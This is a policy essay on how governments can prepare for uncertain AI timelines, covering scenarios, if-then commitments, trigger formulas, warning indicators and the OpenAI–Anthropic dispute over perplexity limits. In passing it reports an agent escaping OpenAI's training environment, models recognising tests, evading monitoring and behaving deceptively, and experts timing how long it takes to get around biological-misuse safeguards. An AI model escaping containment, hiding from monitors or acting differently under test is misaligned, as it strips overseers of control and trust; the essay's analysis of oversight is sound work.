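Winter and Bullock go further and want governments to spend almost without limit on such preparations. They argue that even a measure with a 95% chance of being wasted is worth its cost. In the agency example it wouldn't be, because a 5% chance of working gives an expected benefit of only 0.36 for a cost of 1. The loss would have to be about 28 times the cost for the measure to break even. Winter and Bullock would reply that the loss is vastly bigger than that, which may be true, but the same argument can justify any amount of spending.

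The main objection is that powers created for emergencies can be misused. Winter and Bullock concede this, and leave broader emergency powers off their list. They write that the US Department of War appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. Preparation also doesn't protect anybody until someone acts on it. A government that has excellent information about a dangerous model but no legal authority to stop its release may spend the crucial months passing a law.

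People who want firm rules now think the government should have authority over AI before a serious accident happens. Their strongest point is that society wouldn't recover from some accidents, so it couldn't learn from them. Two examples of this approach are Amodei's June proposal, which would let the government block a model that failed independent tests, and a system of licences like the one for new medicines.

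The usual objection to legislating early is that lawmakers are bad at predicting technology and slow to repeal their mistakes. In 1992 the US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete. This is the first half of the Collingridge dilemma, that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on. The objection is strongest against rules for dangers that nobody has yet observed. It is weaker against Amodei's proposed tests for cyberattacks, because AI has already found serious flaws in software.

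Others, including Kokotajlo and Christiano, would slow or pause AI so that safety work can catch up. A delay would also give every slow measure more time. In the agency example, if AI arrived one term later than forecast, starting now would be worth 9 instead of 6.2, and a government that waited until next term would still gain 6.2.

The example doesn't count what people would lose in the meantime, such as medical treatments that arrive later. A pause in one country might also achieve little. Winter and Bullock expect authoritarian governments to continue their research, and in April 2026 they saw no realistic chance that an international treaty would soon prohibit frontier AI development. Ord was more hopeful in July, and thought a ban on superintelligence and a treaty about it between the United States and China were both possible.

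Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades. They would rely mainly on resilience, which means strengthening the defences that limit harm whoever builds the AI, for instance by fixing software flaws faster and improving protection against disease. A hospital with good computer security is safer in every scenario, including ones where the dangerous model comes from a country with no AI laws. Resilience also avoids concentrating AI in a few licensed companies.

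It works best against many small harms, from which people can recover and learn, and offers less protection against a single catastrophe. Winter and Bullock argue that leaving AI to the market, as some libertarians want, makes sense only if AI never becomes about as dangerous as nuclear weapons, which nobody would let private individuals buy.

A government could combine much of this. Better testing, incident reports and computer security fit all four positions, and none requires a forecast more precise than "perhaps soon". The main disagreement is over measures that restrict companies before the danger is obvious. Better forecasts would help settle it, but so would better evidence about *q*, the chance that a rule written today will turn out to be wrong.

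### What official scenarios have changed

Several official bodies have responded to the uncertainty by writing scenarios. There is little public evidence so far that these have changed a decision.

In February 2026, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress slows, AI in 2030 handles well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. If it continues, AI can do many professional computer tasks that take people a month. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at mental work. The experts consulted for the paper had little confidence in their own predictions, and it neither rules out any of the scenarios nor gives probabilities for them.

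The scenarios use evidence up to October 2025 and are already partly out of date. AI agents can now often finish well-specified programming jobs that would take people weeks, which is beyond what the "slows" scenario allows for 2030. The slower scenarios are still plausible on reliability and unfamiliar problems. OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* mentions one use of the scenarios, as a contribution to another report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, rather than to a policy.

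The British government has gone further in telling officials how to use its scenarios. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set that officials wrote in 2023 with help from over 70 experts. The original team chose five big uncertainties and two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the ones that made no sense, leaving 13, and experts voted to reduce these to five. The new scenarios cover a similar range, from "Slow Burn", where AI disappoints, to "Take-Off", where AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental work and has hidden goals of its own.

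The five scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that departments can add their own policies and see what happens. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists the questions officials should ask: where a plan fails in each scenario, which changes would help in several of them, and how they would notice that one of the scenarios was approaching. Officials can also choose a future they would like and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. The exercise is a simple version of robust decision-making, with five futures instead of thousands.

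The Government Office for Science says departments across government have used the earlier scenarios to test policies, but it doesn't name a policy that changed as a result. Such changes may never become public, since a department that drops a weak plan early has no reason to announce it. The office also didn't publish its 2023 scenarios until April 2025, by which time AI had changed a great deal.

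The British scenarios, like the OECD's, come without likelihoods. The Government Office for Science argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve uncertainty this deep. That is reasonable if the aim is to find weak points, but without likelihoods a minister can't tell whether a scenario deserves a tenth of the budget or half of it. Readers can't infer likelihood from the number of scenarios either. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, built its AI scenarios from nine yes-or-no questions and left out some plausible combinations because they mattered less for policy. One was a future in which anyone can download powerful models and no large-scale misuse follows.

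The Bank of England has used scenarios in setting interest rates. Its *Making scenarios add up* reports that scenarios have helped people with different views focus on how the economy works. It adds that it is hard to judge how extreme a scenario is without some picture of the overall risks, and recommends using probability distributions alongside scenarios. Odds like Kokotajlo's, split by presidential term, could serve as the probability distribution for AI scenarios.

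The Bank has also made the most concrete decision of the three bodies. In March 2026 Bloomberg's *Bank of England to Scenario Plan an AI Shock Amid Job Loss Fears* (2026) reported that it would simulate an AI shock to the economy and might add the results to its tests of banks. Parliament's Treasury Committee had accused it of waiting to see what AI would do and recommended AI-specific stress tests. The Bank rejected the accusation in a letter published in April, according to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). In the letter, the Bank promised that the scenarios would help its stress tests cover "a wide range of plausible outcomes", according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*.

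In November the Bank confirmed that threats from advanced AI would be part of its 2027 test of whether financial firms can keep operating through disruption. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) adds that the Bank is preparing an exercise on how the authorities would handle several cyber incidents at once.

This decision is only loosely connected to scenario work. The scenarios that the Bank described in April were about the economy and financial markets, whereas the 2027 test is about sophisticated cyberattacks. Pressure from the Treasury Committee may have mattered as much as any scenario. The test is still a good example of a measure that doesn't depend on the date, because banks need to survive cyberattacks even if AI improves no further.

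## Setting triggers and watching for them

Many measures, unlike the Bank of England's cyberattack test, would be wasteful or harmful if AI came late. A government can tie those measures to an observable result instead of a date. It decides now what it will do if, say, a model passes a certain test, and then watches for a model that does.

### If-then commitments

In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky describes how AI developers might make this kind of promise. If a model can do X, the developer holds it back until protections Y are ready. Karnofsky worked on the idea with METR in 2023 and credits the term to an earlier paper. According to Harvard's profile page *Holden Karnofsky*, he now works on Anthropic's version, so he has a stake in how well such promises work.

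Karnofsky's main example is a model that can talk someone through making a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model crosses what he calls a tripwire if it would give that person a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, for instance more than 10%. Under his proposal, the developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such help. It must also store the model where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both shouldn't even keep the model. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) later proposed six capabilities that might serve as tripwires.

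Nobody can test for the example capability directly, since that would mean asking volunteers to build the weapon. Testers could give volunteers harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty, but this is slow and expensive, so in 2024 they mostly gave models questions about chemistry and biology. Answering questions is much easier than guiding a weapons project, so a model that fails is probably safe, but passing doesn't show that it is dangerous. Karnofsky suggests that developers leave a buffer by acting when tests show the capability is near.

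The promise appeals to people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive. Those who expect it soon can expect the promise to force action soon, while others can expect the promise to require little more than the tests.

A commitment also needs an owner and a deadline to be usable as a plan, and Karnofsky's definition includes neither. Without them, everyone may agree that the trigger has gone off and still wait for somebody else to act. A complete commitment might read: "If government testers find that a model can break into a simulated hospital network in half of its attempts, the health minister will, within 30 days, order every hospital to switch on the backup systems it has already bought."

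Karnofsky concedes that if-then commitments don't suit every risk. They work best for a small number of distinct catastrophes that somebody can prevent. Harms that build up through many small incidents are hard to specify in advance, and it may be better to notice and respond to them as they occur.

### Company policies and laws

By the middle of 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies that tied protections to dangerous capabilities in their models. OpenAI's policy had a "high" level, at which it wouldn't release a model without enough protection, and a "critical" level, at which it would stop developing the model. Google DeepMind listed dangerous capabilities but chose the protections case by case, so it hadn't committed in advance to a particular response.

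In 2025, two of the companies acted before they were sure a model had reached a trigger. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May under stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI did much the same in July with its ChatGPT agent. This is a sensible way to use a buffer, though the companies alone decided how close to the trigger a model had to be before they acted.

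The commitment to watch now is Anthropic's threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI progress, which the company has said it may soon meet. Anthropic chose the threshold, holds most of the data and announces the result, with METR's review as a partial check.

Laws tend to be clearer about who must act and by when. Under the EU's AI Act, a company has two weeks to tell the European Commission once it knows that a model's training will pass 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 gives developers of models above 10²⁶ operations 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The largest of these developers must also publish a policy setting out their own thresholds and protections, and face penalties of up to $1 million for breaking it. SB 53 thus makes voluntary promises enforceable, but the penalty barely constrains a company that promises little.

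Competition is a harder problem, because if only the most careful company pauses, it loses its lead and the world may be no safer. Karnofsky suggests an escape clause, which releases a company from its commitment if a rival that has made no such commitment is close to overtaking it. OpenAI put a similar clause in its policy in April 2025. These clauses are understandable, but they weaken a promise most during a race, when people most need companies to keep it. Karnofsky thinks the system will eventually need regulation and probably international agreements.

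Somebody in 2020 might have promised to pause AI development if a model ever behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' goals. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, argues that models have since done such things or come close, so companies should act as if they had made that promise. But nobody wrote that promise, and a person in 2020 might have meant something much worse than a model misbehaving in an experiment. Still, people do get used to each new ability as it arrives, so a threshold that once sounded alarming can look ordinary when it is reached. A written threshold protects against that only if it has a specific test.

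### How early to set a trigger

A trigger has to go off early enough for the measure to be working before the danger arrives. If AI's time horizon doubles every *d* months and the measure takes *L* months to put in place, the horizon will grow by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*) in the meantime. To find the trigger, divide the danger level by that factor:

trigger level = danger level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

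Suppose a government fears AI that can complete 40-hour tasks at 80% success, perhaps because such an AI could run a long hacking campaign alone, and its countermeasure takes 18 months. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows about 23-fold in that time (4.5 doublings), so the trigger is 40 ÷ 23, or about 1.8 hours. If it doubles every seven months, it grows only about 6-fold (2.6 doublings), and the trigger is 6.7 hours.

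News also takes time to reach the government. If it learns of a result three months late, the effective lead time is 21 months, and the trigger falls to about 1 hour at the faster rate and 5 hours at the slower one. The table shows other lead times for the same danger level:

| Time from trigger to working measure | Trigger if a doubling takes 4 months | Trigger if a doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
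| 6 months | 14 hours | 22 hours |
| 18 months | 1.8 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 21 months (18 plus a 3-month reporting delay) | 1 hour | 5 hours |
| 3 years | 5 minutes | 68 minutes |
| 5 years | 4 seconds | 6 minutes |

Using the wrong doubling time can make a measure late or early. If a government sets its trigger at 6.7 hours and the horizon doubles every four months, it will have about ten months before the danger arrives, so a measure that takes 18 months to prepare will be nearly eight months late. If it sets the trigger at 1.8 hours and the horizon doubles every seven months, the measure will be ready more than 13 months early. Which mistake is worse depends on the measure. Keeping hospital backups for an extra 13 months costs some money, but a ban on releasing models could cost a great deal over the same period.

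Even someone who tests new models promptly will see some triggers late, because AI improves in jumps. In May 2026, a single model raised the longest 80% horizon METR had published from 1.5 hours to 3.1. For anyone waiting for 1.8 hours, that model would have overshot the trigger by about three months of progress at the faster rate.

A government that waits for more certainty will act even later. The bottom of METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was less than half the central estimate. If the estimates double every four months, waiting for the bottom of such an interval to pass the trigger, rather than the central estimate, would delay action by nearly five months.

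### When the trigger has already gone off

The formula can give a trigger level that AI passed long ago. For a five-year project, it might give the ability to complete four-second tasks, which AI already has, so there is nothing left to wait for. A trigger can replace preparation only if the lead time is shorter than the time left before the danger.

The 18-month example already fails this test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can reportedly handle tasks that take a person about a working week. If that is its 50% horizon, and the gap between its 50% and 80% horizons is the same as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon is about 7 hours, which is above both triggers. The remaining 2.5 doublings would take about 10 months at the faster rate and 17 at the slower one. Both are less than 18 months, so the government should already have started.

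The government can still make a trigger useful by shortening the lead time. If officials draft the rules, hire the testers and agree on the tests now, only the last six months of work will remain. The trigger then rises to 14 or 22 hours, which has not yet been reached. This keeps most of the value of being able to decide later, but the government must pay for preparations it may never use.

Preparation is also the only choice when no measurement will be available before the harm, as when an AI escapes from a company whose tests outsiders can't see. And the formula depends on the danger level, which is usually a guess. If the true level is 10 hours instead of 40, every trigger in the table is four times too high.

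### What to watch

No single indicator gives an early warning of everything:

| Indicator | What it warns of | When the warning comes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | AI that can do long jobs alone | Often weeks after a model's release | Testers run out of long tasks; messy work may lag far behind |
| Tests held back from developers | Particular dangerous skills, such as hacking | Before release, if the developer gives testers access | Questions leak; models may recognise a test |
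| Automation of AI research | Faster progress in everything else | Early for the company, late for outsiders | Companies keep the data secret; staff misjudge their own speed |
| Incidents | Loss of control and actual misuse | After something has gone wrong | Companies miss or hide cases; more use also means more cases |
| Adoption and labour data | Effects on jobs and productivity | Months or years after the change begins | Statisticians revise figures and reword questions; other causes interfere |
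| Training compute | Which models need testing | Before training ends | Better methods need less of it; thresholds age |

A trigger can fail completely if the benchmark it relies on saturates. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the history of MMLU, the multiple-choice test whose scores tournament forecasters mispredicted. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't get much above 93% without cheating, and a trigger set at 95% would never go off, however capable AI became.

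One remedy is a combined index such as Epoch AI's. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the index, describes its method, item response theory. The method assigns each test a difficulty and each model an ability, and a model's expected score on a test depends on the gap between them. Because all the tests share one scale, nobody has to run every model on every test. The shared scale also lets a harder test take over when an easier one saturates, but the index still fails if no one makes the harder tests.

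Sarma and colleagues want governments and charities to pay for tests that AI companies can't train on. Some would get new questions every month, some would generate questions during the test, and some would stay under strict access controls outside the companies. Sarma and colleagues also want much more frequent monitoring, because at the fastest credible rates of AI progress, a yearly assessment would arrive too late to inform a decision.

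The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, often before release, already publishes trends of this sort. In December 2025 it reported that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. The best models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from less than a tenth in late 2023. Its experts also timed themselves getting around safeguards against biological misuse, which took ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. A government can therefore set triggers on safeguards as well as on abilities.

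With an eight-month doubling time, the trigger for the 18-month measure would be 8.4 hours. But the institute's figure is a year old, and if progress in hacking has sped up since, that trigger would come too late. A government worried about hacking should still use the rate for hacking rather than the rate for software in general.

The automation of AI research is probably the most important thing to track for anyone who fears sudden acceleration, and it is the hardest to see. Sarma and colleagues say that no company wants to be the only one to publish figures on how much of its research is automated, since rivals would learn from them and regulators might react. They suggest that companies agree on a common way to measure this automation. Without one, outsiders have to rely on reports like METR's on Anthropic, in which most of the best evidence is redacted.

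Incidents are a late indicator, but people take them seriously. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its training environment, a more drastic step than any it has publicly taken in response to a test score.

Training compute, by contrast, can be roughly known before the model exists, so a law can tell a company in advance that it will have to do tests. But in early 2025 Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws around the world assumed that AI improves mainly through bigger pretraining, just as companies were turning to models that spend longer reasoning about each answer. Better training methods also make a threshold outdated. If they make training three times as efficient every year, after two years a company can build an equally capable model with a ninth of the computing power, and a dangerous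 model could fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper, so more and more ordinary models rise above it. A compute threshold is a reasonable way to choose which models to test, as in Amodei's proposal, but a poor way to decide which are dangerous.

### RAND's triggers

Sarma and colleagues propose two triggers. They say planners who assume that AGI is far off should revise their assumptions if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research.

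AI arguably met the software condition within a year of the proposal, at least for jobs that are well specified and easy to check. But the condition doesn't set a success rate or define what sort of project counts, so a planner who doesn't want to revise anything can easily argue that AI hasn't met it.

The research condition may be close to being met. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research by August, and if the odds kept growing at the earlier rate, the share would have passed 50% in about October. But people still supervise that work, and nobody has defined "substantially". An agency that adopted these triggers would need to add the missing definitions, choose who decides, and specify an action beyond reconsidering.

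The agency would also have to decide how many indicators must agree before it acts. For example, three independent indicators might each detect a real danger 70% of the time and give a false alarm 10% of the time. If any one of them is enough, the agency catches 97% of real dangers but has a 27% chance of a false alarm. If it requires two, it catches 78% and the chance of a false alarm falls below 3%. The agency could therefore start a review when any one indicator goes off, and take expensive action only when two do. Real indicators are less independent, since the same test scores affect several of them.

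### The dispute over perplexity

In late November, OpenAI's leaders proposed a new indicator, perplexity, as the basis for limits on all the leading companies. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the case for it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

To measure perplexity, researchers show a model a text that wasn't in its training data, one token (a word or part of one) at a time. They record the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that came next. The log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is the average of −log(*p*), and a lower value means better predictions. With natural logarithms, a model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would score about 0.69.

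Pachocki believes that most new abilities come from better prediction, which perplexity measures. Perplexity also gives one number for every model, doesn't depend on how much of the research AI did, and hasn't saturated as exams do. He expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects models to get better at noticing when people are testing them. He therefore wants companies to agree on a limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross it until they have better ways to understand and monitor AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

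On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they would loosen the limits as safety methods improve and require evidence of safeguards before a company passes each one. They didn't propose where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In the terms used above, the proposal has an indicator and an action, but no level, owner or deadline.

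The trigger level is hard to set because the trend has just changed. OpenAI published log-perplexity figures for 13 models, measured on its own code. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. A limit 0.05 below the best current model would have been more than two years away at the old rate and is about four months away at the new one. If a measure takes 18 months to put in place, its trigger would now have to be 0.23 above the limit, which is more than twice the whole improvement from 2022 to early 2026. The new rate covers less than a year and may not last, but if it does, a government that planned with the old rate would have no time to react.

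Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures, offered to work on shared measures and called loss an excellent research tool. His main objection is that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success.

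Loss is an incomplete measure of capability, as OpenAI's own models show. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (*OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应*, 2026). A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

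Kaplan also thinks that companies could easily make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would also push them towards reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of teaching models to do things people don't want. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its training exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track what finished models can do, how well they can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

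Log-perplexity is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split words into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models find a passage equally hard to predict, with −log(*p*) adding up to 70. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 140, their log-perplexities are 0.7 and 0.5, so the second model would look much closer to the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this if everyone used the same text.

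Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could assemble such a text fairly easily. They worry more that companies would game the limit. A model that could never produce the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable, and subtler tricks would be harder to spot. Companies would also keep finding better methods during the pause, so AI could improve very quickly if someone lifted or broke the limit. They still support the proposal, so long as a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would gain some time and companies could improve the standard later.

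On the evidence so far, Kaplan is right that loss can't be the only measure. But Pachocki never suggested using it alone, and he listed its omission of later training as a weakness. They still disagree about which measure should make a company stop. Kaplan's alternatives are closer to what people fear, but they are harder for outsiders to verify, and a test might miss a model's ability to evade monitoring in particular. Both companies also have an interest in the answer, since each knows better than anyone else which limit it would reach first.

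The companies in this argument at least say they want limits. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Amodei's latest principles for legislation, which include a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and embedded evaluators who have access to a company like an employee's. These evaluators could check whichever measure the companies choose.

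### Revising the plan

Fixed review dates stop people from revising a plan only when the news suits them. Reviewing every three months is reasonable, since a horizon that doubles every four months grows by about 70% in a quarter and eightfold in a year. The interval between reviews also adds to the reporting delay, so less frequent reviews require lower triggers. If a trigger goes off between reviews, the owner should act without waiting for the next review.

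At each review, the agency should recalculate its triggers using the latest doubling time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. A trigger calculated before then and never revised would have left the agency about half the time it intended.

The agency also needs a written record of its forecasts, which nobody may edit afterwards. Each entry should have a probability, a date and a source that will settle it, such as "a 70% chance that METR publishes an 80% horizon above 12 hours by 30 June 2027". It should also specify what happens if METR stops publishing the figure, as it might once models can do nearly all the test tasks. Each entry should include the reasons for the forecast too, because the agency can't tell from a number alone why a forecast went wrong.

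Scoring shows whether the forecasters deserve trust. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The tournament's superforecasters, who gave a 2% chance of AI reaching gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, scored 0.96 on that question. The experts, at 9%, scored 0.83. One question shows very little, but after a few dozen the agency can compare its forecasters' average score with that of a simple rule, such as assuming the latest trend will continue, and it should use the rule if the rule does better.

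The hardest part is deciding how much one new result should change a forecast. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small pilot with 8 AI experts and 10 superforecasters. They asked how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029, and how various test results would change that estimate. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters. If AI outperformed people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the superforecasters' median would rise to 18%, but the experts' only to 20.5%. A score above the human level on RE-Bench, which uses day-long research problems, would hardly change either group's estimate, because many already expected it.

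An impressive result is no reason to change a plan if everyone expected it. Before a result comes in, the agency can write down how likely it would be if progress were fast and how likely if progress were slow. If the result occurs, the agency should multiply its odds of fast progress by the first number divided by the second. Suppose the agency sees a 30% chance that the horizon is doubling every four months and a 70% chance that it is doubling every seven. If a new result is three times as likely at the faster rate, the odds go from 3:7 to 9:7, and the 30% becomes 56%.

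For steps that are expensive or hard to undo, the agency could add a cap, so that no single result may multiply the odds by more than three until a different group confirms it by another method. Under this cap, a planner who had given a 4% chance to as much acceleration as METR's report on Anthropic described could have raised it to no more than 11% before confirmation. That might well be too low as a forecast, since forecasters in recent years have more often moved too little than too much. The cap should therefore apply only to steps that are expensive or hard to undo, and confirmation needs its own deadline so that waiting for it doesn't become an excuse for inaction. Cheap preparations can follow the uncapped forecast at once.

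The same cap should apply to disappointing results. When GPT-5 fell short of expectations in August 2025, a planner who had given fast progress a 50% chance could have lowered that to 25%, but no further until somebody had checked METR's trend.
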